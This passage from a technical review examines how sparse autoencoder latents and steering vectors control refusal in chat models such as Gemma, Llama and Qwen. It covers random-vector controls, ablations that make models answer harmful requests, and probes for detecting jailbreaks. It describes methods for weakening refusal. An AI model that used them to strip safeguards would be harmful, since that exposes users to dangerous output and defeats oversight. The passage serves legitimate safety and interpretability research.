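On jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, the version that ranks latents by the effect of a small push scored highest overall. With ten latents, it scored 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness and 4.99 for fluency. Harmlessness scores varied little across the six conditions because even the lowest, 4.47, was close to the maximum. The test used only jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

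Four of the ten latents fired on text about safety or on phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six fired on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Morise thinks these six adjust the conversational context. They could also just represent the style of a cautious assistant, and changing that style might be enough to affect the safety scores. In either case, someone looking only for latents that obviously concern refusal would have missed these six.

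### Protecting other behaviour during steering

A gate avoids damage by turning the steering off. *OPIUM* (2026) instead looks for a vector that has the intended effect on some prompts and little effect on others. It deals with two problems. Steering a model towards something useful can make it answer more harmful requests, and steering it towards refusal can make it refuse harmless ones.

A simple remedy for the first problem is to project the refusal direction out of the steering vector, so it no longer pushes the model away from refusal at that layer. *OPIUM* uses this as a baseline, rescaling the projected vector to its original length. But the rest of the vector could still affect refusal through later layers.

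*OPIUM* therefore optimises the vector according to its effects at a later layer. On prompts where steering should work, the activations at that layer should match those under ordinary steering. On protected prompts, they should match a safer reference, such as those of the unsteered model. To prevent over-refusal, the protected prompts would be harmless ones. The model receives the same vector on every prompt, so this can work only if its later layers respond differently to it on the two kinds of prompt. If they do, the vector itself is more specific, unlike a gated latent.

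Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, tested *OPIUM* alongside a remedy that retrains part of the model. They steered three chat models towards corrigibility (a stated willingness to accept correction) and measured how often the models then answered harmful requests. The ordinary steering vector was the average difference in activations between corrigible and incorrigible answers.

In their own method, a transcoder replaces the part of one layer that processes each token separately. They trained it with a temporary steering vector and three goals: steering should make the model's answers more corrigible, the steered model should still respond to harmful requests as the original does, and the unsteered model should stay close to the original on all prompts. They then discarded the temporary vector, froze the transcoder and fitted an ordinary steering vector to its units. This table shows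 harmful compliance rates on three benchmarks held out of training.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary vector | *OPIUM* vector | Ordinary vector, retrained part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.4% | 45.9% | 38.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 25.8% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.9% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 12.3% |

The *OPIUM* vector removed almost all of the side effect on Llama but less than a third of it on the Gemma models. Retraining worked well on all three models, though some of the improvement may come from weaker steering. On Gemma 3 4B, steering raised the average probability of choosing the corrigible answer, the intended effect, by 3.2 percentage points in the original model and 1.0 point in the retrained one. It raised harmful compliance, the side effect, by 34.4 points in the original model and 3.6 points in the retrained one.

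Yu and colleagues treated refusal as the behaviour to protect, so their results don't show whether the method would prevent over-refusal when refusal is the target. And because the method retrains the model to avoid side effects, a reduction in them shows that they are avoidable, but not that the latent was specific in the original model.

### Predicting side effects from the latent alone

Testing every latent for side effects takes a lot of computation. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether properties available before steering could narrow the search. Duan sampled 300 latents in each of four models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) without selecting them for any connection to refusal.

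Duan added each latent's decoder direction at the last token of short passages from Wikipedia and measured two things. One was stability, or whether the latent changed the next-word predictions in a similar way across passages. The other was collateral spread, based on how many latents in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, the change in a later latent $k$ is approximately

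$$\Delta u_k \approx \alpha\,(\nabla_h u_k \cdot d_j)$$

Here $d_j$ is the decoder direction of the steered latent. If the product in brackets is 0.04, steering at strength 1 changes the later latent by 0.04, a negligible amount. If the approximation still held at strength 12, the change would be 0.48. Steering a latent whose direction overlaps with many others is therefore likely to change more of them, and strong steering may change latents that weak steering barely affects.

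The predictions used properties such as how similar a latent's decoder direction was to those of its neighbours, how often it fired with other latents, and how widely it affected the output vocabulary. The rank correlation between predicted and measured collateral spread was 0.63 on Llama, 0.61 on Pythia, 0.56 on GPT-2 and 0.38 on Gemma, where 1 is a perfect ranking. These properties predicted side effects better than a latent's firing frequency or typical activation did.

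Duan then used the predictions to choose among latents that had not been used to fit the side-effect model, and steered with them on new passages. On Llama, the latents predicted to be clean had a collateral spread of 0.209 per unit of effect, compared with 0.281 for those predicted to be messy, but they were not reliably more stable. On Gemma, the two values were much closer, at 0.433 and 0.450. The most useful predictor also varied between language models. When Duan repeated the Llama test with an SAE four times as wide, the predictions still beat the simple baselines, but they helped less consistently in choosing latents. A developer would probably have to refit the side-effect model for each language model and SAE.

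It is unclear how much this would help with refusal. The study changed one token by a small amount, while steering for refusal usually changes many tokens, often by much more. In a further GPT-2 test, doubling the strength weakened the advantage in collateral spread. A useful refusal latent could also score badly on this measure. If it causes refusal by activating later latents, some of the changes counted as collateral are what produce the refusal. To predict over-refusal or lost accuracy, a study would need to measure those outcomes directly, using latents already known to affect refusal.

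## Is the effect specific to the chosen latents?

Zeroing random latents almost never stops Gemma or Llama from refusing, so the compliance that follows zeroing refusal latents depends on which latents experimenters choose. But adding a large vector can weaken refusal even when the vector is random. If adding a large vector for a particular latent weakens refusal, this is therefore little evidence about that latent unless experimenters have also tested random vectors of the same size and found that they don't weaken refusal.

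### What a control measures

When an experimenter changes a latent and the refusal rate moves, the latent may have a role in refusal, or the model may react this way to any change of that kind. A control estimates the general reaction by making a similar change with latents that should have nothing to do with refusal. If $m$ is the refusal rate, the part of the effect that is specific to the chosen latents is

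$$\text{specific effect} = m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{chosen}}$$

Suppose a model normally refuses 90% of harmful prompts. It refuses 30% after an experimenter zeroes its refusal latents, and 80% if the experimenter zeroes random latents instead. Zeroing random latents lowers refusal by 10 points, so 50 points of the 60-point fall are specific to the refusal latents.

The answer depends on how similar the control is to the chosen latents. Zeroing latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary will almost certainly have no effect, because so few of them are active. In the Phi-3 Mini SAE, for example, a random set of 16 latents would contain only 0.02 active latents per token on average. A fairer control uses latents that are active on the same prompts, or matches the size of the change to the residual stream. Another control amplifies a latent for an unrelated topic, as O'Brien and colleagues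 did with philosophy.

### Zeroing random latents

As a control, Prakash and colleagues zeroed random active latents for each harmful prompt, using the same number as in the set their search had found.

| Harmful answers out of 861 prompts | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4 | 71 |
| Latents from the search zeroed | about 284 | about 603 |
| Random active latents zeroed | 5 | 0 |

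The zero for Llama presumably counts only new harmful answers, since the unmodified model already gave 71. The five for Gemma may mostly be the four prompts that the unmodified model also answered. Either way, the gap between the chosen and random latents is far too large to be due to chance. If ablating random latents had a 1% chance of producing a new harmful answer on each prompt, there would be about a 0.02% chance of seeing none in 861 prompts.

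This control is stricter than necessary in one respect. Many of the chosen latents were inactive at the start, while every random latent was active, so the random ablation may have removed more latents that were contributing something. But Prakash and colleagues don't describe matching the latents by how strongly they fired, and a few strongly active latents can make up more of the residual stream than many weak ones. The chosen latents also had an advantage because the search drew them from those closest to the refusal direction. The control therefore shows that removing arbitrary latents is not enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't show whether other latents equally close to the refusal direction would have worked as well.

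The random control for REINS, which left the rate of harmful answers unchanged, is much weaker evidence. On the smaller of their two main models, Ding and colleagues drew the 16 control latents from the whole dictionary, so probably few of them were active. Their base models also seldom refused, so there was almost no refusal for the control to remove.

### Adding a random latent

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on these models and used refusal as a test case. They picked the latent that steered best among those active on at least five tokens of a single refusal of a hacking request. Then they added its decoder direction at every token except the first, and did the same with a random latent for comparison. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B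 refused prompts from XSTest and from a mixed set of ordinary and harmful instructions.

| Latent added | XSTest, safe | XSTest, unsafe | Mixed set, safe | Mixed set, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 68.5% | 0.8% | 76.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Chosen | 51.6% | 95.0% | 28.5% | 93.0% |

The random latent nearly eliminated refusal of unsafe prompts. Refusal of safe prompts was already rare, and in the mixed set it rose slightly. Qwen3-1.7B behaved similarly. Its refusal of unsafe prompts in the mixed set fell from 41.7% to 0.3% under the random latent and rose to 66.7% under the chosen one.

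For these numbers, He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", so nonsense counted as compliance. They say that random steering disrupts the model indiscriminately. This fits their tests of steering strength, where refusal of unsafe prompts rose to a peak as they turned up the chosen latent, then collapsed to nearly zero. They attribute the collapse to an excessive disturbance of the model's activations. The random latent may have reached that stage sooner, but it's hard to tell because they don't give the strength they used for it.

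The comparison is also biased towards the chosen latent. It was the best of a list of candidates, and He and colleagues picked its strength using results on the same test sets. They didn't select or tune the random latent in this way. Selection alone can produce an apparent effect. If 50 irrelevant latents each shifted the refusal rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of them would typically appear to raise it by about 11 points. A fair control would pick the best of an equally long list of random latents, each at its own best strength.

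Even so, this is fairly good evidence that the *rise* in refusal is specific. The random latent lowered the refusal rate, so a general disturbance is a poor explanation for why the chosen one raised it. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' experiment on Phi-3 Mini, where most of the 52 candidate latents did not raise refusal when clamped. Experiments that weaken refusal by adding a vector are weaker evidence of specificity, because a general disturbance also lowers refusal.

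### Random vectors that produce harmful answers

A model may produce fewer refusal phrases simply because its text has become incoherent. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested for harmful answers instead. They steered chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families with 1,000 random vectors and, on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,000 SAE decoder directions. They instructed another language model to judge the replies and count incoherent ones as safe, so incoherence should not inflate the number of harmful answers.

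In the earlier version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering with random vectors raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the prompt. The abstract of the later conference version gives a lower range, 1% to 13%. The earlier version also reports that SAE latents raised the rate by a further 2 to 4 points, while the later one describes their effect as comparable to that of random vectors. It is safer to conclude that steering with an arbitrary SAE latent carries about the same risk as steering with a random vector.

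Many of the latents that weakened refusal had labels for harmless subjects. None of them worked on even half of the 100 test prompts, and a latent that worked on one prompt usually failed on others, including prompts about the same kind of harm. A latent with a general role in refusal should work more consistently. These effects look more like accidents that depend on the details of each prompt.

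Any chance tendency of the random vectors to point away from refusal seems too small to explain the result by itself. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any fixed direction. A random vector twice as long as the activation would therefore change the component along the refusal direction by only about 3% of the activation's length. However, the effect of a small change may depend on how close the model already is to complying.

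A few harmful answers after strong steering are weak evidence that a latent controls refusal. If one random vector in ten gets a model to answer a given prompt, an experimenter who tries 20 irrelevant latents on that prompt has an 88% chance of finding at least one that seems to control refusal.

### Does size explain the conflict?

The studies in which random changes were harmless set latents to zero, while those in which random changes weakened refusal added vectors. The obvious difference is size. Zeroing can only remove what the latents were contributing, but there is no limit to how much an experimenter can add. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, measure size as the change at each token relative to the activation:

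$$\rho = \frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

A large $\rho$ matters even when the vector has no meaning. A random vector is almost at right angles to the original activation, so adding it makes the activation longer by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. The model's usual rescaling then shrinks everything that was there before by the same factor. Some illustrative values:

| Change | $\rho$ | Strength of the other signals after rescaling |
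|---|---|---|
| Zeroing 10 latents that each contribute 5% of the length | 0.16 | 101% |
| Adding a random vector 0.75 times as long as the activation | 0.75 | 80% |
| Adding one as long as the activation | 1 | 71% |
| Adding one twice as long | 2 | 45% |

The last three rows cover the range of sizes that *The Rogue Scalpel* tested. At the top of that range, the refusal signal would lose more than half its strength even though the steering didn't target it. Every other signal would weaken as much, which probably explains why much stronger steering produces nonsense. The arithmetic doesn't explain why, as steering gets stronger, some models stop refusing before they stop writing coherently. Perhaps refusal tolerates less weakening than fluent writing does, but that is a guess.

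*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* provides more direct evidence, from models that decline questions they can't answer. Random directions had no effect when the added vector was shorter than the activation, but above that length, one of three removed some of the refusals. The directions linked to declining worked at or below the activation's length. The effect was therefore specific to the relevant directions at moderate strengths, but less clearly so at large ones. However, the study tested only three random directions and no harmful requests.

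Zeroing latents can also disrupt the output. Luo and colleagues ablated up to 3,200 latents at once in Gemma 2 9B, and at 3,200 much of the output was incoherent. Yeo and colleagues reversed large random sets of latents, which had little effect on the opening word of the reply.

So size probably explains much of the conflict. Comparing the studies isn't a clean test of this, because they also used different models and scored the replies differently. A better test would add one set of random latents to one model at a range of sizes, including the size of a typical ablation, and score refusals, harmful answers and broken text separately.

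### Vectors for unrelated behaviour

Size can't be the whole explanation, because steering vectors built for harmless purposes sometimes weaken refusal much more than random vectors do on average. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised its harmful compliance rate from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar weakening of refusal in Llama and Gemma models from vectors for purposes such as formatting output as JSON data. According to that paper, steering made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the model's representation of harmful prompts closer to that of harmless ones.

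*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* traces this loss of safety to one component of the steering vector. Removing that component restored refusal with little effect on the intended behaviour. If the vector's length alone caused the damage, removing one component would hardly help, unless it made up most of the vector. Learned vectors may therefore often contain a component that acts against refusal, perhaps because the examples used to build them show a model being helpful.

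Latents for unrelated topics are a harder test than random vectors because they control for the effect of amplifying a pattern the model represents, as well as for the effect of noise of a given size. Clamping the philosophy latent lowered refusal of unsafe prompts by more than 20 points, so a similar fall after clamping another latent would not be enough to link that latent to refusal.

### Dictionaries with random directions

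None of these controls test the SAE's dictionary itself. An experimenter could get similar results from a dictionary that had learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at or near random values and training the rest. In the "frozen decoder" version, every decoder direction stays random. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The "frozen encoder" version fixes the random weights that determine when each latent fires, but trains the threshold and the decoder.

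They compared these dictionaries with fully trained ones on RAVEL, a test of causal editing. The model completes facts about a city, such as which country Paris is in. They replace some of the latents for Paris with their values for Tokyo, trying to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

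| Dictionary | Causal editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.73, and up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.63 |

The scores are for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, at several levels of sparsity. The soft-frozen result is striking, but calling those dictionaries "random" understates how much they had learned. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in some new direction, far more than chance would give. The frozen decoder is the better test of random directions, and full training scored at least 0.10 higher. Training helps, but a dictionary of purely random directions still supports a good deal of causal editing.

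Part of the reason may be that RAVEL trains a mask to choose which latents to swap. With 73,728 directions to choose from, a good selection can do a lot even when the individual directions mean nothing. Selecting refusal latents by their closeness to the refusal direction has the same weakness. In a random dictionary of that size, the closest single direction would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the refusal direction, and the closest 100 would average about 0.07. But their contributions along it add up, while the rest partly cancels out. For $n$ directions that each have a cosine of $c$, the sum has a cosine of about

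$$\frac{nc}{\sqrt{(nc)^2 + n(1-c^2)}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{49 + 99.5}} \approx 0.57$$

Adding all 100 latents would push the model substantially along the refusal direction and could well change how often it refuses, even though none of them has anything to do with refusal. An effect from a large set of latents chosen for their closeness to the refusal direction may therefore show only that this direction matters, which Arditi and colleagues had already found without an SAE. The refusal latents that Yeo and colleagues found were closer to the direction than these 100, with an average cosine of 0.23, so they do seem to reflect something the SAE learned.

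Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They didn't test refusal. Repeating a refusal experiment with a frozen decoder would show how much of the effect comes from training the latents and how much from selecting them.

### Beating a random control is not enough

A set of latents can do far more damage than a random set and still have no special connection to refusal. It may just contain parts that the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, separate these possibilities. For each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, they found the parts of a model that mattered most and set them to zero. Their random control had the same number of parts and the same mix of types. They then added a further comparison, which was to ablate the parts that mattered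 for the *other* tasks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{own}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{specificity gap} = \text{acc}_{\text{other}} - \text{acc}_{\text{own}}$$

Here acc is accuracy on the task after each ablation. Suppose a model gets 80% of additions right, 70% after a random ablation, 20% after losing the parts for addition, and 25% after losing the parts for some other task. Necessity is high, at 0.63, but the specificity gap is only 5 points, so losing the "addition" parts hurts addition barely more than losing the other task's parts.

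Something similar happened with large components (attention heads and the blocks that process each token separately). In most tasks, ablating the selected components did much more damage than ablating random ones, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. The gap for individual neurons was 27 to 29 points.

SAE latents, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma 2 2B, behaved like neurons. Their specificity gap averaged 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy. This shows that sets of latents can be specific to a task, which is encouraging for refusal research. But different examples of the same task mostly relied on different latents. If refusal is similar, a set that passes every control on one prompt may be of little use on another. The six tasks had short answers, though, and none involved refusal.

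The selection method also mattered a great deal. For large components, the results of two methods on the same task were less similar than the results of one method on two different tasks. A control should therefore use the same selection method as the experiment. Otherwise, differences between methods could be mistaken for differences between behaviours.

### What a convincing control would look like

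No single comparison rules out every alternative. For a claim that certain latents cause refusal, a convincing experiment would include most of these:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random latents active on the same tokens and layers, with the same total change in the residual stream | Any change of this size has the effect |
| Unselected latents equally close to the refusal direction | Only the direction matters |
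| Latents that the same search finds for an unrelated behaviour | The latents are needed for everything |
| The best of many random latents, each at its own best strength | The experimenter found the effect by searching |
| The same search in a dictionary with a frozen decoder | The SAE's training adds nothing |

Matching the size takes some care, because two interventions with the same coefficient can differ considerably in size if one covers only the prompt. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), activations in a Qwen model had an average length of about 1,577 on prompt tokens but only 840 on reply tokens. Adding a vector of length 1,000 would lengthen the activation by about 18% on the prompt and 56% on the reply. The layers need to match as well. Luo and colleagues compared two ways of weakening refusal in Gemma 2 9B, with the total size of the change already matched,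 and found that the result reversed when both acted at the same layer.

The Qwen3 study uses one random latent, which gives little information about how much random latents vary. *Steering grids* uses five random directions across a range of strengths and 50 at the strength that matters most. With 50, an experimenter can see where the chosen latent falls in the distribution. If the chosen latent were no different from the random directions and had been selected on other prompts, it would have about a 2% chance of beating all 50.

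## Do SAE latents capture refusal better than a single direction?

A single direction usually controls refusal at least as well as SAE latents do, and it takes much less work to find. Latents are more useful for studying what refusal consists of, because researchers can inspect and test them one at a time. But this works only if the SAE has learned the relevant signals, and SAEs trained on ordinary web text may have learned them poorly.

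### Training data and the refusal direction

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how well SAEs reproduce the refusal direction. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and the same settings, but one was trained on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chat models.

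Averaging over harmful and harmless prompts splits the refusal direction into two parts:

$$r = \sum_j (\bar z_j^{\text{harmful}} - \bar z_j^{\text{harmless}})\,d_j + (\bar e^{\text{harmful}} - \bar e^{\text{harmless}})$$

The sum is the part that the latents reproduce, and the last bracket is the part left in the reconstruction error. Kissane and colleagues computed the sum for each SAE from 64 pairs of prompts and compared it with $r$. The chat SAE's sum came much closer than the web-text SAE's. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

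The latent closest to the refusal direction also differed between the two SAEs. In the chat SAE, it fired mostly on the special tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text SAE, it often fired on or around harmful words such as "bomb", so it looks more like a harm latent. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful instructions, so an SAE trained on it is less likely to learn a latent for them.

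The experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly used SAEs trained on general text, so a search for latents close to the refusal direction may return harm latents only because the SAE has no closer latent.

Training an SAE on chat data mattered more for capturing refusal than training it on the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations with chat data reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations with web text. Standard quality measures only weakly reflected this difference. On conversations, the chat-data SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations, and the web-text SAE explained 75%. However, the study covers one tiny model, with one SAE per dataset.

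Yeo and colleagues ran a similar check on Gemma 2 2B by training its SAEs further on the same chat data. This raised the cosine similarity between the reconstructed refusal direction and the original from 0.86 to 0.98. The share of the original's squared length that the reconstruction misses even after rescaling fell from 26% ($1 - 0.86^2$) to 4%, which is a larger improvement than the slight one they describe.

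In earlier work on Phi-3 Mini, which Kissane and colleagues cite, researchers found they could express a refusal direction as a sum of just two latents, one of which seemed to fire on apologies. Projecting out this sum suppressed refusal better than projecting out the original direction, with no loss of general knowledge. But the original direction may have been a weak baseline, because the researchers had recovered it indirectly from the weights of a modified model. They also tested only 100 prompts and judged safety with a version of Llama Guard.

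### When part of the signal is in the reconstruction error

A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that the latents contain the whole refusal signal, because cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose the refusal direction is $(10, 0)$, the latents contribute $(7, 1)$ and the error contributes $(3, -1)$. The latents' contribution has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the refusal direction, but 30% of the signal is in the error.

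If the 3 units in the SAE's reconstruction error are enough to cause refusal, the model will still refuse after an experimenter zeroes all the latents, even though the latents supplied most of the signal. To test whether the error is responsible, the experimenter could zero the latents again and also project the refusal direction out of the error. If the model complies only when both changes are made, the error was sustaining the refusal.

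Discarding the whole reconstruction error changes how a model responds to attacks even if every latent keeps its value, so it would not solve the problem. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction in six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, then optimised adversarial suffixes against the models with and without this change. The median attack success rate fell from 55% to 19% for one attack method and from 19% to 10% for another.

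They think that the reconstruction makes suffixes harder to optimise. That can't be the whole explanation, because suffixes optimised without the SAE also worked less well once it was in place. On Gemma 2 9B, these suffixes succeeded 21.2% of the time with an SAE that used about 310 latents per token, but only 0.9% with one that used 11. Sparser SAEs usually discard more of the activation, which may remove details the suffix depends on or damage the model so much that it can't write a harmful answer. In either case, an experiment that drops the SAE's reconstruction error needs a baseline that uses the reconstruction with no latents changed.

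### Would another SAE find the same latents?

An SAE starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different latents. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which the latents from a single layer varied significantly with the random seed. The refusal direction doesn't vary in this way, because averaging the same activations over the same prompts always gives the same vector.

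If a refusal latent doesn't reappear in other SAEs, its ablation result is still valid, because the intervention did change the model's behaviour. But it is harder to treat that latent as a natural part of the model. If one SAE has a single latent for refusing and another divides the same signal among five, the number of refusal latents reflects the SAE more than it reflects refusal. A more informative test would repeat the whole search with several SAEs and check whether the selected sets of latents have similar effects, even if no individual latent reappears.

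### Steering with latents and with directions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering methods, though it did not study refusal. It tested 500 concepts, taken from the written labels of SAE latents, at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the researchers generated 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. Subtracting the model's average activations on the other half from its average activations on this half gives a steering vector, and the refusal direction is computed in the same way.

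They then steered the model on ordinary instructions. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any one of them makes the score zero, so a method can't score well by mentioning the concept in nonsense. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

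They also measured detection, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text with the concept than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
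| SAE latent, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by detection on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label and clamped | – | 0.088 |

The difference of averages beat the SAE latents at both detecting concepts and steering, though its lead in steering was modest and prompting steered far better than either. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept nearly closed the gap in detection but didn't improve steering. This fits the other evidence that the latents that best detect a concept are often not the ones that control it.

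Clamping did about half as well as adding the decoder direction, although the gap was much smaller on the larger model. Wu and colleagues found that clamping to a low value changed the text much as clamping to a high one did, which they call odd. Their printed formula may explain this, because it uses the latent's value before the SAE's activation function turns negative numbers into zero. If their code does the same, clamping an inactive latent from −20 to 5 would add 25 units of its decoder direction instead of 5, so even a low clamp could be a large intervention. If the code applies the activation function first, the pattern needs another explanation. Clamping's worse performance here is therefore weak evidence against clamping in general.

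AxBench also tests the latents' labels as much as the latents themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. Selecting latents better helps considerably. After Arad and her co-authors filtered latents by output score, the remaining ones outscored the difference of averages at both Gemma 2 9B layers. The comparison favours the filtered latents, though, because the scores for the difference of averages, 0.322 and 0.158, cover all the concepts, including those whose latents the filter would discard. In a preliminary post in May 2026, Anthropic also reported that a latent's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model.

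AxBench's averages over 500 concepts probably understate how well a single direction works for refusal. Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with one direction in all 13 models they tested, and few of the AxBench concepts are likely to be that easy to control. Refusal is unusually easy to steer because training has already given the model a strong refusal response, which a vector can switch on or off.

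Kissane and colleagues made one of the fairest comparisons on refusal itself. Using 100 harmful requests, they projected out either the refusal direction or a latent's decoder direction at every layer and token, so that only the choice of vector differed. The best latent from the chat SAE slightly outperformed the refusal direction, and the best one from the web-text SAE did worse than both. This is good evidence that an SAE can find an effective direction. But the method ignored the latent's activation, so the test doesn't show what happens when that latent is zeroed. They checked some replies for coherence and left tests of general ability for later work.

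### How a refusal direction acts on the model

SAEs are not the only way to break a refusal direction into parts. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, followed the effects of steering through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections between its components and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the change in the reply. Then they let steering act only through a chosen set of connections $C$ and measured how much of its effect remained:

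$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the score of the steered model's next token minus the score of the unsteered model's next token, $M$ is the set of all connections and $\emptyset$ is the empty set. If $m$ is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 5 when only the chosen connections carry the steering, faithfulness is 9/10. Roughly 10% of the connections were enough for a faithfulness of 0.85.

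On Gemma and Llama, they trained two other refusal vectors by different methods. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more, whereas random sets of that size would overlap by about 10%. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others.

This may help explain why Joad and colleagues could steer refusal in much the same way with geometrically different directions. It also complicates the case for latents, because two latents with dissimilar decoder directions could influence the reply through the same connections. Researchers would need to test each latent's effects separately before treating the two as different mechanisms.

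Cheng and colleagues then studied the attention heads, which select earlier tokens and copy information from them. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average when they stopped it from changing which tokens the heads selected, but 64% when they stopped it from changing the information the heads copied. The steering vector therefore works mostly by changing the copied information.

A vector can also be easier to interpret after the heads transform it. When Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens directly to one of the trained Gemma vectors, it seemed to promote only unrelated strings. When they applied the lens to individual heads' transformations of the same vector, they found words such as "forbidding" and "safety". They chose the displayed words from each head's top 20, so the match with refusal is probably weaker than it looks.

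They also found that setting 85% to 96% of a refusal vector's entries to zero preserved most of its effect. The usual refusal direction therefore contains much that is unnecessary for steering, as one would expect from a difference of averages. But the remaining entries are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no obvious meaning individually.

These findings describe how steering produces or prevents a refusal. An ordinary refusal may use other connections, including those before the steered layer, which the study left out. The study also didn't examine in detail the blocks that process each token separately, although they accounted for much of the effect.

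### Recognising harm and predicting refusal

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expected SAEs to have an advantage in recognising harmful requests. They thought that a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, would generalise better if it used only a few latents, because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, using 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks and disguises.

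Instead, a probe on the full activation did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999 on the same scale as AxBench's detection score. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. On familiar kinds of prompt, a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction scored only about 0.002 lower than one on the original activation. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the extra chat training. An SAE can therefore look adequate on standard harmful requests and still lose information that helps to recognise disguised ones. Studies that explain jailbreaks through latents alone could miss this information.

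Yeo and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. They trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on plain harmful prompts and successful jailbreaks. On the jailbreaks, a probe using only the refusal latents scored 0.85 on Gemma and 0.66 on Llama, while a probe on the full activation scored 0.52 and 0.03.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to from these numbers, because they label successful jailbreaks in opposite ways. Smith and colleagues label them harmful, since the user's intent hasn't changed. Yeo and colleagues want the probe to classify them as harmless, since the model no longer refuses. Their full-activation probe classified about 97% of successful jailbreaks of Llama as harmful, which Smith and colleagues would have scored as correct.

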